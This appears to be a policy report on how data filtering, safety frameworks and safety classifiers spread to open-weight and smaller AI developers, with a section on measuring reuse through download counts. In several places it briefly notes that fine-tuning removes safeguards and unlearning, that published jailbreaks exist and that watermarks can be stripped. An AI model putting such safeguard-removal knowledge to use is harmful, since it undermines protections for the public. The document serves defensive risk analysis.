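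- The filtered models could use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, so a search tool could supply what they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence survived fine-tuning combined with such a prompt.
- Filtering did not reliably prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. The researchers suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and not for general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere.
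- The models were small and less capable than others of their size, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to a frontier model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that OpenAI's researchers found one filter ineffective when they studied it on gpt-oss. Developers often don't document how much data they removed or how much computing the filtering used, which makes it hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

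O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but kept the removed documents private. They also reported that training on deliberately false biology, which they had hoped would protect the models further, gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. This finding could save developers that pretrain their own models an expensive mistake. A company that starts from another developer's weights can't filter data that the model has already learned from.

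### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar to limit hacking ability in a far larger model. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported the decision in October 2026, amid growing fears about AI-powered cyberattacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do.

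On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released version kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, so the cuts put Kimi below a rival it would otherwise have beaten. That fits Moonshot's stated aim, which was to avoid adding to the risk from open models, not to make a model that couldn't hack.

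The method probably differed from that of *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", meaning that Moonshot gave an existing model more training. Moonshot therefore presumably removed material only from this later training, which would have left K3's original knowledge of hacking intact. If so, there is less reason to expect the 9.5-point drop to withstand fine-tuning, and an attacker might reverse it with fairly little compute.

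Hacking is also hard to filter. *Open Technical Problems* lists it as unsolved because the skills used to attack software overlap heavily with those used to defend it. Moonshot was training K3.1 Pro to be much better at programming at the same time, which may explain much of the rise from 33.3 to 81 percent.

It isn't clear whether Moonshot was following published research. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's announcement a launch post rather than a technical report, but praises its frank account of how Moonshot measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits. Moonshot's approach resembles earlier work on filtering, which suggests it may have drawn on that work, but any developer might think of leaving hacking lessons out of the training data. The case is better evidence that a safety practice is appearing outside the American labs than that Moonshot borrowed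 it from them.

### Safety learned from another model's outputs

A developer can also give its model safety behaviour without using a safety tool, by training it on text written by a safer model. Thinking Machines built Inkling from scratch, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reported that the company used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training.

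Behaviour carries over well to a model when its training data demonstrates it. In the character-training experiments, small models took on a persona they had seen mainly in GLM's answers. But Maiya and colleagues had told GLM to act out that persona and written prompts to bring it out.

Training on a model's answers to ordinary instructions seems to transfer much less of its safety behavior. Before Zhang applied any constitution to Llama 3-8B, the model had already been trained on GPT-4's answers to general instructions, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. Llama 3-8B still complied with 71 percent of the harmful prompts, probably because few of those instructions were harmful and the answers therefore contained few refusals to learn from.

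Maiya and colleagues cite research in which a model picked up another model's traits from text that seemed unrelated to those traits. Both models in that research came from the same pretrained weights. This kind of transfer is probably not important for Inkling, because Inkling and Kimi do not share pretrained weights.

Developers who train on another model's outputs usually want its abilities, and they may discard its refusals. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If this is true, the training data probably included few of Fable's refusals, because the outputs would have been selected to raise performance.

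The effect of the Kimi data on Inkling is unknown. Inkling resisted adversarial prompts better than the other open-weight models in its published comparison, but Thinking Machines also did its own safety training, and the scores are only for the finished model. Separating the two effects would require training a second version without Kimi's answers to harmful requests and running the same tests on both.

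## Safety frameworks used as templates

A developer has to decide which test results would be bad enough to delay a model's release. Frontier labs publish rules for making this decision, and some smaller developers have used those rules as templates for their own.

### The parts of a safety framework

A typical framework has five parts. A developer worried that its next model will help criminals break into computers lists hacking as a risk domain, usually alongside biological and chemical weapons. It sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to attack a company's network from start to finish without human help. It chooses evaluations that would show whether a model has reached the threshold, and safeguards that must be in place before it releases such a model. Finally, it sets governance rules for who can stop a release, what outsiders will learn about it and when to revise the framework.

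James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes safety frameworks as nested if-then commitments. If a model crosses a low threshold, the developer might offer it only to verified users. If it crosses a high one, the developer might not release it publicly, as Anthropic decided with its Mythos model. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests that developers could set separate limits for releasing a model's weights.

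A developer could copy a framework's wording in an afternoon, but it would still need its own evaluators and a senior person willing to disappoint customers. A framework can also look complete but have large gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework 0 percent for justifying its exclusions, because the framework doesn't explain why it leaves out manipulation and loss of control. The same framework also scores 0 percent for open-ended red teaming, which looks for risks not yet listed.

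Even frontier labs can struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Zhang writes that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A small developer that copies such a threshold may have no realistic way to check whether its own model has crossed it.

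### From Anthropic's policy to the EU Code

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It required stronger protection against theft and misuse for more capable models, and committed Anthropic to pausing training if it could not provide that protection in time. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

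Also in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral and Z.ai (then better known as Zhipu), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Zhang writes that frameworks have since become a common way for AI companies to signal responsible risk management, but that their effectiveness remains largely untested.

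The EU then made safety frameworks part of one way to comply with the law. The European think tank interface (2025) described the general-purpose AI rules in the EU's AI Act as the world's first binding requirements for model documentation, safety evaluations and assessments of systemic risk. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It requires a signatory's framework to include risk tiers with reasons for them, the safeguards each tier would require, and an estimate of when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The company must finalize the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, reassess it at least once a year, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy.

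The Code encourages some borrowing. Its signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and may use forecasts produced with other providers.

### How smaller developers adapted the form

Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, kept the usual risk domains in its *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024) but promised a full set of dangerous-capability tests, which are expensive, only once its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark. The Korean company Naver published a framework the same year with a schedule similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new evaluations every three months, or whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. Naver's framework called for them every three months, or whenever capability had increased sixfold.

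Borrowing from frontier labs' safety frameworks is easiest to trace in China. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a roadmap for trustworthy AI, proposed early-warning thresholds called "yellow lines" to complement and extend Anthropic's policy. A model below a yellow line would need only basic testing, while one above it would need stricter checks before it could reach a "red line", where the risk becomes unacceptable.

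In July 2025, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, built a full framework around red lines. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they intended it as an example for other developers to adopt. One of the red lines is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and the framework recommends public benchmarks for testing this.

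The Shanghai laboratory also tested existing models against the framework, which gave other developers test results in addition to the framework itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests in seven risk areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow lines for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, which Anthropic's policy had not treated as a risk domain. A February 2026 update with the same title added 17 harder hacking scenarios and a method for patching vulnerabilities automatically.

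### What breaks when the weights are open

Concordia AI then worked with Z.ai on a version for open-weight models, and they published it in November 2026. Z.ai is much smaller than Google or Alibaba, but its GLM-5.3 model has 753 billion parameters and competes with the best open-weight models.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) kept the general framework's red and yellow lines and its six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. At each stage, they looked for measures that assume the developer still controls the model after release, and proposed substitutes. They also took some of the substitutes from other work, including OpenAI's tamper test and the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

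A lab that sells online access to a model can ask customers who they are and refuse those it distrusts, but anyone can use a model released for public download. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people using published jailbreaks to organisations about as well equipped as the developer. They point out that skilled users can help unskilled ones, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and post the result for everyone. In place of customer checks by the lab, they suggest limiting early downloads to approved users and having hosting platforms check customers later. They acknowledge that restrictions on use don't reliably carry over when somebody uploads a modified copy.

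Filters on the hosted service fail because whoever runs the model can delete them. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to build more protection into the model itself, starting with the training data, because safeguards added later are easier to undo. For example, fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues still recommend releasing a safety classifier with the weights, since it can prevent accidental misuse and gives deployers something to build on.

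A developer cannot see what people do with a downloaded model, so it must rely on indirect evidence. It can watch for patterns of abuse on similar hosted services, examine modified copies that people post publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. Watermarks and hidden fingerprints may help investigators trace a copy or its outputs, but a determined user can remove them.

Open-weight developers have no real substitute for rollback, the ability to withdraw a faulty version, so Tse and colleagues ask for more caution before release. They consider tamper tests necessary at that stage and want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced attacker could make it do. An open-weight model should therefore cross a given risk threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

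The framework doesn't give a number for how much lower. Instead, developers are asked to weigh four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the resulting harm. The threshold is crossed when the risk from the first three exceeds what society can withstand. This allows for differences between countries, but two developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results, and both could say they had followed the framework.

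Tse and colleagues also narrowed the list of risks, though they added some that matter more with open weights, such as the lack of enforceable labels on AI-generated content and flaws that spread to every product built on the same model. They left out a separate analysis of loss of control because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse, but they promise to add the risk if the evidence changes. Leaving it out seems a little too relaxed, because a developer could not withdraw an open-weight model that turned out to behave dangerously on its own.

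### The three zones and GLM-5.3

The developer uses its analysis to place a model in one of three zones:

- In the **green zone**, the risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody modifies the model maliciously. The developer can release the weights in full, with documentation and basic safety practices.
- In the **yellow zone**, the risk is tolerable only with safeguards from both the developer and the hosting platforms. The developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by offering online access while it decides about the weights.
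- In the **red zone**, the model has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends or postpones the release. If it discovers this after release, it can only help others to defend themselves.

Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. They don't say which zone the model belonged in, but Z.ai handled it much like a yellow-zone model.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the model's ability to turn those flaws into working attacks then grew more than the company had intended. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, up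 from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2.

According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then online access was widened, and the weights were released last. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists paid subscriptions and online access as available when the weights had not yet been released. Z.ai had therefore let paying customers use the model before it finished the safety evaluations, though it could still monitor those customers and cut off their access.

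Z.ai already had partners. More than ten teams had tested real software with its models since GLM-5.2, including teams from Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu lab, according to *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and began reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases. This work gave defenders a head start, but two weeks is a short time for the owners of affected software to write patches and for users to install them.

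Z.ai released the weights on 28 August (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026) under a licence that permits commercial use and fine-tuning. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that a company with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before it offers the model to others as a service. This condition gives the biggest hosts some responsibility for oversight, in line with the framework's advice. It doesn't affect small hosts, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

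Outsiders can't judge from the release documents whether the two weeks of testing justified the decision. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives detailed benchmark scores, including for hacking, but no results from the safety evaluations. The framework that followed in November makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to follow them for its next model. Still, Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 earlier in the year, so delaying a release and publicly explaining its reasoning were a considerable change.

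### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk a new release adds to that of the models and tools already available. A developer behind the frontier can use this idea to justify a release without showing that its model is harmless. If people can already download three models that write convincing phishing emails, a fourth adds little risk, and withholding it would mostly inconvenience honest users. Thinking Machines relied on this argument for Inkling, whose test results resembled those of other open-weight models.

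This reasoning also lets a developer rely on other companies' evaluations. Thinking Machines ran its own tests, but a developer with less money might only show that its model scores no higher than an older one on a public benchmark, then cite the older model's safety report. If the older model's developer had done the same, nobody would have examined either model properly.

The result can also depend on which model is used for comparison. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, well below the 78.0 percent that Z.ai reported for Anthropic's Fable 5, so it added no new capability compared with Fable. But it was a large step up from Kimi K3, which scored only 32.2 percent despite tying with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model on a general index. Kimi is the more relevant comparison for an attacker who wants to work unobserved, because Anthropic can filter Fable's answers and close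 accounts.

After the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make cyberattacks considerably worse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be smaller than such warnings imply. In July, American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. That finding may not hold for GLM-5.3, which scored higher than Kimi K3 and was not part of the test. Open weights had also helped defenders, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after American models refused to assist.

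Tse and colleagues accept the marginal-risk argument and base a developer's duties on how its model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model level with them needs standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance. For a model well below them, simplified evaluation and industry self-governance are enough. A small developer therefore doesn't have to repeat a frontier lab's entire test programme for a model that poses little new danger.

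One weakness of this scale is that it compares models with the best closed models, which keep improving. An open-weight model that matched Fable 5 on ExploitBench would have needed standardised evaluations in August 2026. If closed models later reach 95 percent, a new open-weight model at Fable 5's level might qualify for the lightest treatment, though it would be just as useful to an attacker. If nobody had released an equally capable open-weight model in the meantime, the developer would be making that ability freely available for the first time, with less testing than it would have needed in August 2026.

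Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up across releases, even if each release looks acceptable on its own. For example, if developers accept any release that raises the total risk by no more than 5 percent, ten releases could raise it by as much as 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically and adjust their thresholds. They also want a developer to retest the affected parts of a model whenever it changes the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use, instead of relying on an earlier assessment.

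Thinking Machines likewise does not consider it enough to show that a model does not advance the most dangerous capabilities. It also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to reach. For more capable models, it proposes to widen access in stages. One stage would let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, which would give them much of the benefit of open weights while the company could still monitor them and revoke access. Thinking Machines has not decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, and plans to publish a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping.

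### What the law requires of smaller developers

The EU Code lets a provider rely in part on another model's assessment. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that signatories must normally have independent outside experts evaluate a model. A provider can skip this if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code, with comparable benchmark performance as part of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that providers of similarly safe or safer models need not publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports.

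These exemptions do not remove the provider's duty to assess the risks itself, so it can't just submit another developer's safety report. The provider also has to know enough about the earlier model to make the comparison, which is easiest with its own model or one whose weights it can download. A developer could therefore avoid paying outside evaluators by building a model similar to a well-tested open-weight one.

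The Code applies marginal-risk reasoning most directly to security. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows that the Code's rules on preventing model theft don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download. This exemption is sensible, since a thief would gain little. For any other model, the security duty ends when the provider publishes the weights.

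Small and medium-sized companies can also give less detail in their model reports, as far as their size and capacity require. Samwald and colleagues say that these companies should have simpler ways to comply, which may include exemptions from some reporting. But a small company still needs a framework if its model poses systemic risk. The AI Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission says that the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. A developer that fine-tunes someone else's model is usually outside this group, though it can become a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's capabilities or risks. The EU's rules took effect in August 2025, and enforcement powers followed a year later.

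In the United States, state laws use both computing power and revenue to decide who is covered. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. All of them must report critical safety incidents and publish certain information when they release a new model. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must publish a safety framework. A well-funded start-up could therefore train a very large model without having to publish a framework in California.

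New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's law requires a safety framework from a ten-person firm that runs a downloaded chatbot and filters it with Llama Guard.

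## Measuring reuse and return contributions

Small firms rarely have to disclose that they use another developer's safety tool, so researchers have to estimate reuse from public traces such as downloads, derivative models, software dependencies, traffic on hosted services, citations and mentions in model cards. None of these directly measures how many chatbots have a working filter.

### What a download count contains

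Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, shows how many downloads each model had in the past month. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files that software needs to load the model, usually a small settings file called config.json. This includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it, so a program that only checks whether its saved copy is current can add a download.

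Hugging Face counts downloads more strictly for datasets. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as a single download.

Many model downloads are automatic repeats. Software teams often run tests whenever somebody changes the code, and if the tests load a model from Hugging Face, each run can add a download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests kept downloading OPT-125M, a small old model that hardly anyone was using. AI coding agents also add to the traffic. Hugging Face has recorded tens of millions of requests from them, though not all were for models.

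*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds that this inflation is worst for small models, which take few computing resources to load in tests. It reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Many safety classifiers are small, so their download counts probably include a lot of automatic traffic.

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to correct for some of this. They counted at most one download per user per day, and for many of their results they ignored downloads of any model more than a year old. The second rule excludes a lot of downloads by outdated automation, but it would also exclude a company's download of a two-year-old version of Llama Guard today.

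Download counts can also greatly understate use. A company may download a classifier once and use its own copy to check messages from a million customers. Cloud hosts do the same for their clients, and some developers get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope. Some downloads from Hugging Face are not counted. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, the counter can stay at zero if a model has no recognised settings file, or if a user's code fetches the weights but not that file.

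Even the all-time download totals are unreliable. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user who recorded them daily reported that Qwen3.5-4B's total fell from 19.7 million on 8 June to 18.0 million on 13 June, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell 10.4 percent over the same five days. Hugging Face staff replied that this was a known issue.

### Comparing gpt-oss with its safety classifier

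The download page for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two policy-reading classifiers, showed 5,595 downloads for the month before 24 August 2026. Stephen Casper and colleagues reported in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b, the chat model the classifier is based on, had over 3 million downloads a month. The first figure is about 0.19 percent of the second.

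Some of the other 99.8 percent of gpt-oss-120b's users may run a classifier. One problem with the comparison is that the two figures come from different dates, but this probably matters least. Lambert and Brand give gpt-oss-120b 37.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, an average of about 3.9 million a month since its release. Using that average would give a ratio of 0.14 percent.

A bigger problem is that the 5,595 downloads cover only one of the classifiers a gpt-oss user could install. OpenAI recommends the 20-billion-parameter version for faster responses, and it did about as well as the larger one in OpenAI's tests, so many developers presumably choose it. Others use Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard. The smallest Qwen3Guard had 1,334,225 downloads in the month before 11 June 2026. Dividing that figure by 3 million gives 44 percent, an equally useless estimate of the share of gpt-oss users who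 have a filter.

Many companies also never download the classifier they use. Cloudflare runs Llama Guard for its customers, and NVIDIA offers a later version, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, as an online trial service. A host might serve thousands of companies from a single download.

Repeated automated downloads alone could produce the same ratio. Suppose every user of gpt-oss-120b downloaded the classifier once in a 30-day month, and their automated tests downloaded the chat model 18 times a day. The chat model would have 540 downloads for each download of the classifier, a ratio of 0.19 percent, even though every user had the classifier.

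The ratio also includes users who do not need a filter, such as a researcher testing the model's arithmetic or someone using it at home to summarise letters.

The 5,595 figure suggests that few developers fetched the larger classifier directly from Hugging Face that month, especially since it probably includes some repeat downloads. Judging whether that is a poor result would require comparing it with classifiers of similar size and age. Lambert and Brand make this kind of comparison for language models with their Relative Adoption Metric, which divides a model's downloads at a certain age by the tenth-highest figure that models in its size class had reached at that age. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after release, and the tenth-highest figure was 500,000, so it scored 4.8. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b scored about 20.

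Nobody seems to have calculated such scores for safety classifiers. Lambert and Brand focus on general language models, partly because small specialised models such as classifiers can dominate the download figures. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that the most downloaded of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face was a detector of sexually explicit images, published by Falconsai, which is not a frontier lab.

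### Checking the figure for Qwen3Guard

PromptLayer, which sells software for managing prompts, reports on its page *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B* that the smallest Qwen3Guard model has been downloaded 3.1 million times since its release. Qwen's own page for the model does not confirm this total, because it shows only the downloads for one month, 1,334,225.

Both figures could be right, because the model had been available for more than eight months by June 2026. But PromptLayer may have mistaken a busier month's figure for a total. This is an easy mistake to make because the "downloads" field in Hugging Face's data service covers only the past 30 days, and users have to request the all-time total separately. The monthly figure is safer to cite, along with its date.

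Either figure is large for a safety classifier, but the model has only 0.6 billion parameters, so it is convenient for automated tests. Its downloads could come from thousands of companies or from a few badly configured test systems.

### Copies and derivative models

Developers often download a model from someone other than its maker. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage models for easier use accounted for over 22 percent of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, keeps its own download count, which shows 2 million for *gpt-oss-120b*.

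Such copies can matter much less for safety classifiers. The account project-free-llama's copy of the small Llama Guard 3 had 74 downloads in a month, and Hayanie's converted copy of Qwen3Guard, *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B-GGUF*, had six. Adding these copies to the official counts would change almost nothing, though two examples cannot establish a pattern.

Derivative models are better evidence than downloads that somebody worked on a tool. Uploaders to Hugging Face can tag a model with the one they started from, and researchers use these tags to trace how models are related. Lambert and Brand found that 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Qwen models. They left out copies that only changed the file format and derivatives with five or fewer downloads, but spam still distorted their figures for June 2024.

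A model with many derivatives may have prompted little new work. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, of which 13 were compressed versions and only five were fine-tuned. A derivative of a chat model also does not necessarily make anything safer. OpenAI built its safeguard model from gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

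The tags miss private models and those whose uploader left the field blank. They also record only shared weights, so they would not link NVIDIA's safety classifier to Llama Guard.

Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights without relying on tags. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. The methods also work less well on models trained on another model's answers.

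### Software dependencies and hosted traffic

A program that uses a classifier has to name it in its code or in its list of required software, so researchers can search public code for these names. The image-processing library Albumentations has such a census of its users, which covers 634 public projects from 523 owners and excludes pages that only mention the library.

A similar census for Llama Guard would be more informative than a download count, because each entry would be an identifiable project. It would still include abandoned experiments and demonstration programs, such as Cloudflare's sample, and it would miss most commercial chatbots, whose code is private. It could also miss projects that use Llama Guard indirectly. For example, Mozilla.ai's documentation describes a library that runs Llama Guard and returns its results in a common format. A developer who uses this library may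 name it in the code but choose the classifier in a settings file.

For hosted models, the usual measure of use is the number of tokens a service processes. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many companies, supplied Lambert and Brand with monthly figures for its ten most-used open models. One customer who submits very long documents can add as many tokens to a model's total as hundreds who ask short questions. A classifier outside the top ten would not appear in these figures, however many companies relied on it.

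Models can rank very differently by token count than by downloads. Meta's Llama models had 476 million cumulative downloads by March 2026, second only to Qwen's, but their share of OpenRouter's top-ten token traffic had been zero since August 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2 percent of that traffic within about a month of its release without a comparable number of downloads.

Longpre and colleagues did not rely on OpenRouter because it has a limited range of models and users, and because its figures overrepresent models that are hard to get elsewhere. Lambert and Brand are less concerned about differences between measures, since they find that the available ones correlate strongly and show the same broad trends. This supports using the measures to compare Chinese and American models, where the gaps are huge, but gives less support for using them to estimate how many companies use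 one classifier.

The hosts have much better data. Cloudflare could count the customers who send messages to both a chat model and Llama Guard, which would roughly measure how many use a filter. It still might not know what those customers' software does with Llama Guard's verdicts.

### Citations and model cards

Citation counts mostly measure a tool's visibility among researchers. Casper and colleagues cite Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard as useful contributions to safety but did not use any of them in their study. A citation index would still record three citations, which a reader might mistake for three cases of reuse. Citation counts also leave out a company that runs Qwen3Guard every day but publishes no papers.

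Model cards, the documents that describe a model on its download page, cover many more developers. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67 percent of the models they examined, with a median length of about 238 words. Derivatives tended to have shorter cards than the models they were built from, with more text taken from templates. A derivative's card could therefore easily omit credit that the original card gave to a borrowed safety tool.

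Copied documentation can also inflate counts of reuse. The project-free-llama page reproduces Meta's model card for Llama Guard, including its reference to Anthropic's prompts. An automated search would count the page as a second project that credits Anthropic, though nobody had done any new work with the prompts.

*What do we know about Hugging Face?*, by Jones, Jiang and colleagues, reports a strong correlation between a model's popularity and the quality of its documentation. A survey of model cards will therefore tend to have better information on popular models than on obscure ones, which often come from small developers.

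### What ten open-weight developers documented

Casper and colleagues surveyed developers' documents to see which safeguards the developers reported. They used download figures from 15 October 2025 to pick the ten most downloaded organisations among those that had released a general-purpose model that year. They then chose the most downloaded model from each, treating models that shared a report as one family.

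They then checked the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard that matter especially for open-weight models: curating training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing that resistance, releasing the model in stages, and tracing its copies.

Six of the ten families documented some safety-related data curation. IBM gave it a section for Granite-3.3. OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 each had about a paragraph on it, and Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 had one to three sentences. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it for DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B or Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Some of the six described only later safety training, not filtering of the pretraining data.

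Only OpenAI reported a tamper test. No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing copies. Casper and colleagues also examined several image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes. Among their developers, only those of FLUX and Alibaba's Wan mentioned safety-related data curation, and none mentioned the other four safeguards.

According to the survey, "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and the results are not a scorecard. A developer may have used a safeguard without documenting it, or may have decided that no available method worked well enough. The survey also did not judge quality, so a one-sentence mention of filtering could describe more effective work than a long section.

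The survey is little help in understanding small developers, since most of these organisations are large companies that could easily write more. It also can't show how much they borrowed. Casper and colleagues left out separate safety classifiers because these are easy to remove, so the survey didn't count the ones from Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA. The download figures predate OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard by two weeks. The count of tamper tests is also out of date, because Thinking Machines reported one for Inkling in July 2026.

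### A ledger for Qwen

Judging whether a developer takes more than it gives requires a record of both for the same developer. A simple ledger could list what the developer borrowed, how it adapted what it borrowed, whom it credited and what it contributed back. The entries below for Alibaba's Qwen team come from its Qwen3Guard page and technical report, and from documentation by Casper and colleagues and by NVIDIA.

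| Item | Borrowed | Adapted | Credited | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard's weights | None; Qwen started from its own Qwen3 base models | Trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses | Its own base model | Open weights in three sizes |
| Qwen3Guard's hazard taxonomy | Unclear; some categories resemble MLCommons hazards | Added a "controversial" label and categories for jailbreaks and political falsehoods | No outside source on the model page | Public definitions of nine categories |
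| Safety training for Qwen3-4B | WildGuard, as an independent judge | No change reported | Named in the technical report | The reward formula and test results |
| Qwen3 chat models | Unknown | Unknown | One to three sentences on data curation, with no mention of the other four safeguards | Open weights, which NVIDIA used to label examples for its own classifier |

The ledger lists Alibaba as both a user and a contributor of safety tools. It borrowed at least one classifier to check its results, and it released another that has had over a million downloads in a month. Some entries are marked "unknown" because Qwen may also have used other companies' safety data to train its chat models, or done a great deal of safety work of its own, and readers could not tell from the documents in the table.

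The same method works for people who use Qwen's models. The discussion page for the smallest Qwen3Guard model received nine threads in about 11 months. Six proposed changes to the documentation or labels, one was about the unsafe categories, and one reported an error when running the model in vLLM. The ninth advertised an unrelated model.

That is very little for a model with so many downloads, but users may report problems elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, directs users of gpt-oss-safeguard to a community run by ROOST and promises to use their feedback in later releases. Improvements to a company's private copy would leave no public trace.

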